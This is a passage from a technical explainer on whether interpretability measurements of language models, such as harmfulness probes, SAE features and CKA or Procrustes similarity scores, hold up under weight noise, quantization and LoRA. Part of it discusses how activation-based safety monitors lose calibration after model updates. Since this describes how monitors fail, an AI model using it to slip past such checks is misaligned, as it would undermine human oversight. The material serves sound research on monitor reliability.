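# Testing whether measurements of a language model's internal representations survive weight noise, quantization and LoRA

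## What is measured inside a language model, and what it means for a measurement to survive

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a language model between input and output. It analyzes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input. A representation-level measurement is a number or verdict computed from activations rather than from output text. Examples include a classifier's judgement that a request is harmful and a score for how similar two models are internally.

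In a perturbation study, researchers test such a measurement by making a small, deliberate change to the model and measuring again. If the result holds, the finding becomes somewhat more credible. If it doesn't, the model's internal representation may have changed, but the difference may also come from the measuring tool, the size of the perturbation or the analysis.

### Activations and the residual stream

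The models here are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Training sets a transformer's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that then stay the same whatever the user types. The activations it computes from an input depend on both the input and the weights, so a change to the weights can disturb a measurement of them even when the prompts are identical.

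A transformer is a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running sum that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, it holds 4,096 numbers per token, so we can picture an activation as a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

Researchers usually record this vector after one chosen layer, but they differ in which tokens they use. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages the vectors of the last eight tokens of a prompt, while other studies use only the final token's vector or average over the whole prompt. Two measurements of "harmfulness at layer 12" may therefore use rather different vectors.

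### Four kinds of measurement

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on labelled examples to read a property from activations. A linear probe computes a score *s* = *w* · *x* + *b* for an activation *x*, where training sets the weight vector *w* and the offset *b*. Only the component of *x* along *w* affects the score, so a change to the model that moves *x* at right angles to *w* leaves the score unchanged.

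The running example here is a probe for harmful requests. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained such probes on Gemma-2-2B-it, a Google model of about 2 billion parameters tuned to follow instructions, and on the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan used up to 1,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public collection with labels for harm, making half of them harmful where possible, and held out 30% for testing. At each of six depths, Duan fitted five probes to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, each on a different subsample.

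Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Duan's harmfulness probes started with a median AUC of 0.946 across both models and all depths. Blocking requests also requires a threshold, and because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't measure whether that threshold is still in the right place.

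A steering vector is a direction *v* in activation space. The researcher adds a multiple of it to an activation *x* while the model runs, giving *x* + α*v*, to try to change the model's behaviour. The direction may be the weight vector of a probe, or the difference between the mean activations of two groups of prompts. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) used probe weights, with strengths α from −2 to 2, in models that turn sentences into vectors. It measured the largest fall in the probe's accuracy, which shows how the activations respond to steering. It did not test effects on generated text.

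Unlike probes and steering vectors, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the researcher to name a property in advance. It is trained to rewrite each activation as a few active features out of many thousands, on the theory that a network packs more features into its activations than they have dimensions. Researchers then try to work out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied a public SAE with 16,384 features to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found that 7,144 of them were active on more than one token in a thousand. Duan compared the activity of each of these 7,144 features on the same tokens before and after a change to the weights, and counted a feature as surviving if the correlation exceeded 0.9.

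Similarity scores are the least specific of the four. The researcher feeds the same prompts to two models and computes a single number for how alike their activations are. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance are common choices. Other scores start from a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), the table of distances between the activations of every pair of inputs, so 50 prompts yield 1,225 distances. Drift is the measured difference between the original and the perturbed model on the same inputs. These scores are easy to apply because they need no labels, but a researcher cannot tell from a drift of 5% alone whether the harmfulness probe still works.

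### Why researchers change the weights

One practical reason for these tests is that the model people use often differs slightly from the one researchers studied, because operators compress it to save memory or adapt it to a task. Duan's work on monitors starts from this premise but doesn't count how often it happens. Research practice gives the premise some support. Tsatsos loaded the two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models at 4-bit precision to fit them in memory, and Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, ran most of their experiments on 4-bit models.

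Whether a probe still works after the model changes matters more when the probe is part of a safety system. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites Kramár and colleagues, who say their findings informed the use of misuse-detecting probes in Google's Gemini. Training a new probe after every change means collecting labelled prompts and extracting activations again, so an operator would want to know when the old probe is still good enough.

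The other reason is scientific. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights, and another training run with the data in a different order would have produced different weights. If a concept direction disappears when the weights change very slightly, it may be specific to that checkpoint rather than a general fact about how such models work. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The closest finding, which Duan cites from Paulo and Belrose (2025), is that SAEs trained on identical data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. This shows variation in the SAEs used to measure the model, but is little evidence of variation in the model itself. A perturbed copy is also a poor substitute for a second training run, since it stays close to the original checkpoint. Surviving small weight changes is arguably a minimum requirement for a general claim, but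 it is far from proof.

Studies of this kind use three sorts of perturbation:

- **Gaussian noise** is a random change, in which the researcher adds to each weight an independent number drawn from a bell curve. It serves no purpose beyond the test, so it gives a baseline for how far a measurement moves when the weights shift in no particular direction.
- **Quantization** is a rounding change, which stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 in place of 16, and so moves it to a nearby value on a coarser grid. Engineers design it to save memory while disturbing the model's outputs as little as possible.
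- **A low-rank adapter** (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation) is normally a learned change: the original weights stay as they are, and training adjusts a compact correction that is added to some of them. The training data shape the correction, which may therefore push activations along the very direction that a probe reads.

The small open models discussed here range from Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, to models with 7 to 9 billion, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Their weights are public, which these experiments require. Other groups have already published SAEs for some of these models, including the Gemma Scope collection for the Gemma-2 family.

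Compute matters as much, because a perturbation study mostly repeats the same measurements under different conditions. Raju applied all three perturbations at several strengths to 16 models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. Duan's work on monitors covers 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and random seed. Nobody could run so many tests on the largest commercial systems without the developer's help, and it is not yet known whether the results carry over to those systems.

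### Three meanings of "survives"

A measurement survives in the plainest sense if the measured value stays the same, within a tolerance fixed beforehand. It survives in a more practical sense if the frozen instrument (a probe, vector or SAE fitted on the original model and applied unchanged to the perturbed one) still works. It survives in the most demanding sense if the scientific conclusion still follows. A measurement can survive in one of these senses and fail in another, as the probe for harmful requests shows.

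One value that can be measured is the direction in activation space that separates safe from unsafe prompts. Tsatsos measured this direction in four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and in two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one. This training changes a model more than a typical perturbation does. The direction rotated by 17° to 35°, so the measurement fails a test that requires the direction to stay the same. But when the base model's probe was applied unchanged to the successors, its AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?").

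Part of the explanation may be geometric. Under simple assumptions about the shape of the classes, the rotation alone should have left the probe with 82% to 86% of its separation between them in the reasoning models. The probe kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos reads this as consistent with some of the rotation having gone in directions at right angles to *w*, which would not change the probe's output, but presents the pattern as exploratory. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models, so the amount of rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

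Whether a probe still works after a model is updated depends on what it is used for. In Duan's study of monitors, the median AUC of the harmfulness probes fell by 0.024 across all updates. That is less than half of the 0.05 that Duan had defined in advance as a big drop, though 36% of individual cases crossed that line. The probes look considerably worse to a user who needs few false alarms. Such a user would look at recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful prompts caught when only 1% of benign prompts trigger the alarm. Its median fell by ten percentage points.

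Those figures pool results from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and the larger Qwen model, and from both quantization and LoRA, so they do not describe any one probe. The recall figure is also coarse. The held-out set is 30% of 1,000 prompts, and half of it is benign, so a 1% rate is only one or two of about 150 benign prompts.

Shire and Kim tested the threshold on much larger samples of 2,000 to 6,000 benign test prompts. They set it so that a probe flagged 1% of benign prompts, froze both probe and threshold, and replaced the model with a publicly released update. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons.

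Suppose, for example, that the benign scores follow a bell curve, and that an update raises every score, harmful and benign alike, by one standard deviation of that curve. The prompts stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but a threshold that used to flag 1% of benign prompts now flags about 9%. An operator who checked only the AUC would miss this increase.

A conclusion drawn from the probe can remain true after the frozen probe has failed. For example, a researcher might infer that the model represents harmfulness in a form that a linear classifier can read. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases, these recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was mostly still there and the old probe's direction was slightly wrong. Comparative conclusions, such as a claim that one layer carries the property more clearly than another, may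 also survive a general fall in the scores, provided that the order holds.

A measurement can also survive changes to the weights when the claim based on it is poorly supported. Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier given only the text of the prompt. The probes' AUC was higher by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous. The probes therefore partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. Even if such a probe kept its AUC under any amount of noise, rounding or adaptation, the claim that the model represents harm itself would be no better supported than it was on the original weights.

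## How representational change is scored, and what each score ignores

A similarity score reduces the difference between two models to a single number, so it ignores some differences. Three scores recur in studies of perturbed language models: linear CKA, Procrustes distance and the rank correlation between two RDMs. To compute any of them, a researcher runs the same *n* prompts through both models and records one activation of *d* numbers per prompt. This gives two tables, *X* for the original model and *Y* for the perturbed one, with a row for each prompt and a column for each dimension.

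### Three ways to compare the same activations

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear CKA for comparing neural networks. The researcher first centres both tables, which means subtracting from each column its mean over all prompts. Then

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. There is an equivalent and more intuitive way to get the same number. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every pair of centred activations, then take the cosine of the angle between the two tables. CKA is high when the two models arrange the prompts in the same way relative to each other. The corresponding drift is 1 − CKA.

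Procrustes distance also usually starts from centred tables. It uses the rotation *R* (reflections count too) that brings the original activations as close as possible to the perturbed ones, and reports what is left:

Procrustes(*X*, *Y*) = min over *R* of ‖*XR* − *Y*‖,

often as a fraction of ‖*X*‖. The square of this minimum is ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …), where the σ's are the singular values of *X*ᵀ*Y*. They measure how strongly the two sets of activations vary together along a series of matched directions. The numerator of CKA is σ₁² + σ₂² + …, so CKA gives the strongest shared directions much more weight.

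The RDM score compares the cosine distances between prompts in two models. For prompts *i* and *j* with activations *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, the distance is 1 − (*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ)/(‖*x*ᵢ‖ ‖*x*ⱼ‖), which depends on the angle between the activations and not on their lengths. The researcher computes this distance for every pair of prompts in each model, then takes the Spearman correlation (the correlation between ranks) of the two lists. The drift is 1 minus that correlation, so it is 0 if both models put the pairs in the same order from closest to farthest, however much the distances themselves have changed.

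Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should stay the same when activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled, but should change under other linear maps. They prove that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same result for any two representations with at least as many dimensions as inputs, provided the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent in both. With 50 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, for example, such a score could not distinguish between any two representations that meet this condition.

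The table shows how the scores respond to three simple changes. It includes the Shesha feature-split score, which works on one model at a time.

| Score | Rotate all activations | Multiply all activations by one positive number | Add one vector to all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | No change | No change | No change |
| Procrustes distance, centred | No change | Changes, unless both tables are first scaled to equal size | No change |
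| 1 − Spearman correlation of cosine RDMs | No change | No change | Can change |
| Shesha feature-split | Can change | No change | Can change |

A frozen probe has none of these invariances. Suppose a perturbation rotates every activation by 90° in a plane that contains the harmfulness probe's weight vector *w*. CKA is still exactly 1, but the probe now measures what was originally a different direction, and its AUC could fall to 0.5. Or suppose the perturbation adds the same vector to every activation and raises all the probe's outputs equally. The AUC wouldn't change, but a fixed threshold could misclassify some examples, and CKA and centred Procrustes distance would both show zero drift. Zero drift on these scores therefore doesn't show that a frozen instrument still works.

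### Two different scores called Shesha

The name Shesha covers a family of scores, and two of them are easy to confuse. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, defines the feature-split score, which needs only one model. It divides the *d* dimensions at random into two halves, *A* and *B*, and computes a cosine RDM from each half. It then takes the Spearman correlation between the two RDMs and averages it over *K* random splits, normally 30:

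*S*(*X*) = (1/*K*) Σₖ ρₛ(RDM of half *A*ₖ, RDM of half *B*ₖ).

A score near 1 means that both halves of the dimensions give the same arrangement of prompts, while a score near 0 means that the two arrangements are unrelated.

The feature-split score depends on the axes because rotating the activations mixes the dimensions. Each half then contains different information, even though the distances between prompts haven't changed. Raju rotated one set of activations onto its principal axes, the directions of greatest variation. The score fell from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA between the original and rotated activations was 1.000.

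The drift results in *The Geometric Canary* use a different calculation, which Raju also calls Shesha. It compares two models by taking 1 minus the Spearman correlation between their full cosine RDMs, with no split. A rotation preserves every angle between activations, so it doesn't change this score, as Raju notes for full RDMs in *Geometric Stability*.

*The Geometric Canary* reports about twice as much drift with its RDM score as with CKA between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Raju attributes the gap to CKA ignoring rotations, but the RDM score ignores them too, so the gap must have another cause. Raju also suggests that the largest principal components dominate CKA, which remains a plausible explanation.

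Other explanations are possible. Raju scaled every activation to length one before comparing models, so CKA, like the RDM score, works from cosines in these experiments. The two scores then differ mainly in that the RDM score uses ranks and doesn't subtract each prompt's average similarity to the others. Raju defines a version of the RDM score that uses an ordinary correlation instead of ranks, which would help to separate these effects, but the drift tables don't include it.

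### A shift that changes the order of the distances

A score can depend greatly on how it treats a shift common to all prompts. For example, suppose three prompts have the two-dimensional activations A = (1, 0), B = (2, 1) and C = (1, 2), and a perturbation adds (0, −2) to each, giving (1, −2), (2, −1) and (1, 0). The triangle they form keeps its shape and size, but each point now lies in a different direction from the origin.

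| Pair | Cosine distance before | Rank | Cosine distance after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.11 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.11 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.55 | 3 | 0.55 | 3 |

Two of the three pairs have swapped ranks. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5, and the RDM drift is also 0.5. Centring subtracts the mean activation from each set, which removes the shift, so CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0.

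The RDM drift is this large partly because three pairs have few possible rank orders. Fifty prompts would give 1,225 pairs, and a modest shift would reorder only some of them.

The order of the processing steps matters too. If the researcher scales each of the six activations to length one before centring, as Raju did, the shift no longer cancels and CKA falls to 0.96. A pipeline that uses CKA can therefore be sensitive to a common shift even though the CKA formula ignores it.

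Whether a shift should count as drift depends on what the measurement is for. A shift is arguably irrelevant to a claim about which prompts a model treats as similar, but it may be the most important change for a probe with a frozen threshold.

### Why 5% drift means different things

The scores also have different units. Suppose the perturbed activations are *Y* = *X* + *E*, where *E* is a random error unrelated to *X*, and let *e* = ‖*E*‖/‖*X*‖ be its relative size. A residual distance reports ‖*Y* − *X*‖/‖*X*‖, which is simply *e*. A correlation-like score divides the overlap between *X* and *Y* by the product of their sizes. The overlap is still ‖*X*‖², because *E* contributes nothing on average, while *Y* has grown to ‖*X*‖√(1 + *e*²). So

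correlation = 1/√(1 + *e*²) ≈ 1 − *e*²/2.

One minus the correlation therefore grows with the square of the error. An error of 5% gives a residual of 5% but a correlation-based score of only about 0.12%. The correlation-based score doesn't reach 5% until *e* is about 0.33, so crossing a 5% threshold on that score takes an error more than six times as large as crossing the same threshold on the residual.

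In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju added Gaussian noise to 26 sentence-embedding models and published averages that allow a check. The noise level doubles with each row below.

| Noise level | Procrustes drift | RDM drift | CKA drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.04 | 0.061 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 0.08 | 0.122 | 0.033 | 0.024 |

The Procrustes column doubles at each step, as predicted for linear growth. The RDM and CKA columns roughly quadruple, as predicted for quadratic growth, though rounding makes the first CKA step hard to read.

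The quadratic coefficients are larger than the simple rule predicts, though. If we take the Procrustes column as *e*, the RDM drift is about 2.2*e*² and the CKA drift about 1.6*e*², compared with 0.5*e*² under the rule. (Raju does not make this calculation.) The RDM drift therefore reaches 5% when the Procrustes drift is about 0.15, and the CKA drift reaches it at about 0.18, both well below 0.33.

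This is probably because these scores compare pairs of prompts. Each dot product is computed from two activations, both with errors. If the errors reinforce each other, the relative error in the dot product is close to 2*e*, and the rule then gives (2*e*)²/2 = 2*e*². The constants also vary between models, so no fixed factor converts one score into another. In Raju's 16 causal language models (those that predict the next token), the same calculation at noise level 0.02 gives about 9*e*² for the RDM score and 5*e*² for CKA.

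Converting a correlation-like score into an angle is a partial remedy. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) applies the arccosine to CKA to spread out values near 1. Because arccos(1 − *e*²/2) is approximately *e*, this also restores linear growth. When we apply it to Raju's averages at noise level 0.10, we get angles of 0.33 for the RDM score and 0.28 for CKA, both larger than the Procrustes drift of 0.15. In the original units, Procrustes was the largest at 15.4%, compared with 5.4% for the RDM score and 3.9% for CKA.

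Calling one score "more sensitive" than another may reflect little more than the choice of units. For example, at the smallest LoRA perturbation, Raju reports 1.50% drift for Procrustes and 0.04% for the RDM score, a ratio of 37, and attributes the gap to noise that builds up in the many weak directions. But if RDM drift were simply 2.2 times the square of Procrustes drift, 1.50% would become about 0.05% without any such mechanism. Raju's claims about early warnings and false alarms have the same problem because they rest on a common 5% threshold.

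### When a few dimensions dominate

CKA squares the strength of each shared direction, so one direction with a large variance can outweigh all the others together. Suppose activations have 100 independent directions, one with a variance of 100 and the other 99 with a variance of 1 each. A perturbation leaves the large direction alone and replaces the values in the other 99 with unrelated numbers of the same variance. With enough prompts, CKA is about 100²/(100² + 99) = 0.99, a drift of 1%, while the Procrustes distance is about 100% of the size of the original activations. If the harmfulness probe reads one of the 99 weak directions, it stops working even though CKA has barely changed.

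This is a practical concern because transformers often have a few dimensions whose values are far larger than the rest, which researchers call massive activations. Their effect depends on whether they vary between prompts:

- If a huge value differs from prompt to prompt, it dominates CKA, as in the example above.
- If it is nearly the same for every prompt, it acts like a common shift. Centring removes it from CKA and Procrustes distance. Without centring, it makes all activations point in almost the same direction, so every cosine distance is tiny and the ranks depend on small differences between nearly equal numbers.

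Massive activations also tend to occur at particular tokens, such as the first token of a prompt. An average over the whole prompt includes them, but the last token's vector may not, so two studies of the same model and layer can get different results just because one used the average and the other used the last token.

A single direction can account for most of a CKA score. When Raju removed the leading principal component from a set of activations, CKA between the original and modified versions fell to 0.27, although the modified version's feature-split score was still 0.95. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows mathematically that scaling features unequally or duplicating a feature can lower raw CKA between representations that are exactly equivalent under the paper's own definition of alignment. RDM comparisons have the same weakness.

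Irrelevant noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that adding strong random noise to one of two identical representations lowers their CKA to at most the order of √(*k*/*P*), where *k* is the number of signal dimensions and *P* is the number of inputs. The noisy representation still contains the signal, so a low CKA does not by itself show that the signal was lost.

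According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Davari and colleagues altered the activations of several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, while leaving the network's behaviour almost unchanged. The survey also describes work on BERT, an early language model, and ResNet, an image classifier, in which Procrustes distance generally tracked changes in behaviour better than CKA did. However, the evidence it reviews is limited, and it identifies no measure that performs best on every test. Because Davari and colleagues manipulated the activations deliberately, their result shows that CKA scores can be misleading but provides little evidence of how often quantization or noise makes them so.

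### Too few prompts for the number of dimensions

The standard formula for CKA is biased upward when there are few prompts and many dimensions. Even unrelated random numbers produce some covariance between nearly every pair of dimensions, and CKA adds up the squares of these covariances, which cannot cancel. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for independent data with uncorrelated dimensions of unit variance, the expected sum of squared covariances is *d*²/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of prompts and both models have *d* dimensions. The CKA score for such unrelated data therefore grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n* while *n* is large compared with *d*.

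*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes an approximation for the CKA of random data. For two sets of activations with *d* dimensions and *n* prompts each, it simplifies to *d*/(*d* + *n* + 1). With 50 prompts and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, two unrelated sets of random activations would have a CKA of about 0.99. With 1,000 prompts it would still be 0.80, and getting it down to 0.05 would take about 78,000 prompts. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer than 4,096 directions, so the bias is probably smaller in practice.

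Murphy and colleagues found that the problem can still be severe with real data. They compared image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brains as they looked at the same pictures. Shuffling the brain responses so they no longer matched the pictures hardly reduced the standard CKA score.

The debiased form corrects this. It starts from the table of dot products between prompts, whose entries we can call *a*ᵢⱼ, and sets the diagonal to zero, because the dot product of a prompt with itself contains no information about how prompts relate. Each off-diagonal entry then becomes

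*ã*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢⱼ − (sum of row *i*)/(*n* − 2) − (sum of column *j*)/(*n* − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)).

Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two tables after this adjustment. It can be slightly negative, and it was about zero for the shuffled brain data. Raju used the debiased form in *The Geometric Canary*, so small-sample bias is unlikely to explain why CKA measured less drift there, even with only 50 prompts per set.

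The standard form of CKA is biased, which usually makes drift look smaller than it is in a perturbation study. The easiest safeguard is to shuffle the prompts in one of the two tables and compute the score again. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) did this with 25,000 samples and up to 2,048 dimensions, and found a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 after shuffling.

Gröger and colleagues extend the idea to any similarity score. They shuffle many times, set the new zero at a high percentile of the shuffled scores, and rescale so that a perfect match is still 1. This is useful for Procrustes distance, which has a similar baseline. But a slightly perturbed copy of a model is obviously related to the original, so scoring above the new zero is a rather easy test here. Shuffling sets the bottom of the scale but doesn't measure how much drift to expect from a harmless change.

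Debiasing CKA for the number of prompts does not correct the error that comes from recording only some of the dimensions. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that this error makes CKA too low on average. If the number of recorded dimensions equals the intrinsic dimensionality of the activations (roughly, how many directions they use), the score is about half its true value. This is mainly a problem for neuroscience, where nobody can record every neuron. With an open language model, a researcher can use all the dimensions.

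### PRISM: from drift in activations to a change in loss

None of these scores measures how much worse a model has become at predicting text. *PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) connects representational change to prediction quality for the last layer, where the connection is simplest. There the model multiplies each activation by a fixed matrix, the prediction head, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A limited change in the activation can therefore cause only a limited change in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the correct next token.

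Let *Z*_T and *Z*_P hold the last-layer activations of the original and the altered model for *n* tokens, and let ρ_T and ρ_P be their typical lengths (the root mean square over tokens). For any rotation *W*, expanding the square gives an exact identity:

‖*Z*_T − *Z*_P*W*‖²/*n* = (ρ_T − ρ_P)² + 2ρ_Tρ_P(1 − Ω).

Here Ω is the sum of the products of matching entries in *Z*_T and *Z*_P*W*, divided by ‖*Z*_T‖‖*Z*_P‖. The term (ρ_T − ρ_P)² is the scale mismatch, which is zero if the activations have kept their typical length. The remaining term is the shape mismatch.

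If the two lengths are equal, the identity gives a relative residual of √(2(1 − Ω)), so a small value of 1 − Ω can correspond to a large residual. For example, Lin and Sun's 4-bit NF4 version of Llama-3.1-8B has 1 − Ω = 8.75% on the MMLU benchmark, but by the identity its residual is about 43% of the typical length of an activation.

By default, Lin and Sun set *W* to the identity, so they apply no rotation, and they don't centre the activations. Rotations and shifts shared by all activations therefore count as drift. This makes sense for quantization and LoRA because the altered model inherits its coordinates from the original, and both the rest of the network and a frozen probe still read activations in those coordinates.

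The full bound on the change in loss is

|change in loss| ≤ *K*√((ρ_T − ρ_P)² + 2ρ_Tρ_P(1 − Ω)) + √2 ‖Σ^½(*WH*_T − *H*_P)‖.

*K* is the largest distance between any two token vectors in the original prediction head (2.61 for Llama-3.1-8B). *H*_T and *H*_P are the two heads, and Σ is the uncentred covariance of the altered model's activations, so the last term measures how far the heads differ in the directions the activations occupy. With the default *W*, this term is zero if the head hasn't changed, as in standard LoRA.

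The head term can be used to find a cause that activations alone would not show. In a 6-bit version of Qwen3-8B tested on the SQuAD question-answering benchmark, Ω was 0.9997 but the bound was 104, and three quarters of that bound came from rounding the prediction head.

Lin and Sun tested whether the bound ranks altered models correctly. For quantized variants of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, its Spearman correlation with the measured change in loss averaged 0.875 across five benchmarks. For LoRA checkpoints of Llama, the average was 0.831. On the quantized variants, 1 − CKA averaged 0.899, which was not a statistically significant difference from the bound. PRISM has an advantage when there is very little data. In a separate test on Llama, a version of the bound that uses the best rotation had a correlation of 0.93 with either 8 or 512 reference sequences, while 1 − CKA dropped to 0.90 with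 8.

These correlations somewhat overstate how well the score ranks variants. The quantized variants run from 8 bits down to 2, and almost any measure of damage would separate the extremes. The LoRA checkpoints come from successive steps of the same training runs, so any quantity that grows steadily during training will rank them well if the loss also grows steadily. The ranking is less reliable among variants of similar quality, as four of the Llama results on MMLU show.

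| Variant of Llama-3.1-8B | Ω | Bound on change in loss | Measured change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 0.9989 | 22.96 | 0.0002 |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 0.9299 | 136.69 | 0.1422 |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 0.9125 | 155.36 | 0.0750 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 0.7751 | 267.72 | 0.3658 |

NF4 has the larger bound of the two 4-bit variants but only about half the damage.

The table also shows that the bound is loose, exceeding the measured change by a factor of about 700 for the 2-bit variant and more than 100,000 for the 8-bit one. A model that guessed uniformly among Llama's 128,256 tokens would have a loss of 11.8, so a bound of 23 rules out very little. Lin and Sun give two reasons why the bound is so loose. It is calculated as if the model were maximally sensitive at every token, although a confident and correct prediction hardly responds to a small change. It also adds up the sizes of the changes,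 whereas increases and decreases in loss partly cancel when averaged. They therefore recommend PRISM for ranking and diagnosis, not for estimating the loss.

The same reasoning applies to a linear probe at any layer. If an activation moves from *x* to *y*, the probe's score changes by *w* · (*y* − *x*), which is at most ‖*w*‖ times the distance moved. The change reaches this limit only when the whole movement lies along *w*. In 4,096 dimensions, a movement in a random direction typically has a component along *w* of only 1/64 of its length. A large residual may therefore barely change the harmfulness probe's score, while a much smaller one along *w* may change it enough to make the probe fail.

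## Gaussian weight noise as a controlled random change

To perturb a model with Gaussian noise, the researcher takes each tensor *W* (a block of weights that the model stores together, usually a matrix) and draws a block *E* of the same shape. Its entries are independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The perturbed tensor is

*W*′ = *W* + σ · *s* · *E*.

Researchers vary and report the noise level σ, and the scale *s* converts it into the units of the weights. If *s* = 1, each weight changes by about σ. If *s* is the standard deviation of the tensor's entries, each weight changes by about σ times the size of a typical weight.

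### Why the noise level needs a scale

The perturbation size is ‖*W*′ − *W*‖/‖*W*‖. For a tensor whose entries average about zero, this comes to σ · *s* divided by the tensor's standard deviation. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and random weights produces outputs about as large as its inputs if the weights have a standard deviation of 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. For such a matrix, the same σ can describe very different changes, depending on *s*.

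| Noise level σ | Perturbation size if *s* = 1 | Perturbation size if *s* is the tensor's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.64% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 64% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 640% | 10% |

A noise level of 0.01 can therefore disturb the matrix slightly or nearly destroy it, and the reader can't tell which from σ alone.

With *s* = 1, tensors in the same model also receive different amounts of noise relative to their standard deviations. At σ = 0.01, the noise is 100% of the standard deviation for a tensor whose standard deviation is 0.01, and 20% for one whose standard deviation is 0.05. Scaling the noise by each tensor's own standard deviation evens this out, except in normalization gains, which are lists of multipliers that help control the size of a transformer's activations. If the gains in a list are nearly equal, their standard deviation is close to zero and they receive almost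 no noise. A study should therefore state which tensors it perturbed, as well as σ and *s*.

Rounding can also erase very small noise when the weights are stored. Many open models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers differ by roughly 0.4% to 0.8%. A weight that moves by 0.1% usually rounds back to its old value, so a measurement could appear to survive noise that left most weights unchanged. Adding the noise in 32-bit arithmetic and keeping the result in 32 bits avoids this.

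### From one layer to many

Suppose a layer computes *y* = *Wx*, with *m* outputs. The noise changes its output by σ*s* · *Ex*. Each entry of *Ex* is a sum of independent standard Gaussians weighted by the entries of *x*, so it is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖*x*‖. Over all *m* outputs, the change has length about σ*s*√*m*‖*x*‖.

If the original weights also behaved like independent random numbers, with standard deviation *s*_W, the output would have a length of about *s*_W√*m*‖*x*‖. Dividing one by the other gives

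relative error ≈ σ*s*/*s*_W,

which is simply σ when *s* is the tensor's standard deviation. The weak point is the assumption about the original weights, because training fits them to their inputs. If a trained layer responds to its usual inputs three times as strongly as a random matrix would, the relative error is only σ/3.

The usual rough estimate for a chain of *L* layers makes three further assumptions: each layer adds a new relative error of σ, each passes on the error it receives at the same relative size, and the errors from different layers point in unrelated directions. The squares of unrelated errors add, so the total is √(*L*σ²) = σ√*L*. With 32 layers, as in Llama-3.1-8B, noise of 1% gives an error of 5.7%. If the errors all pointed the same way, they would add up to 32%.

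A transformer isn't a plain chain, however, because each layer adds its result to the residual stream, and new noise affects only that addition. Suppose the additions all have the same length and unrelated directions, and start from a stream that is close to zero. Suppose also that each addition inherits the relative error of the stream that the layer reads, in a direction unrelated to the errors already there. The squared relative error then grows by σ²/*l* at layer *l*, rather than by σ², and the total after *L* layers is

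σ√(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*L*).

For 32 layers this is about 2σ, so noise of 1% gives an error of 2%.

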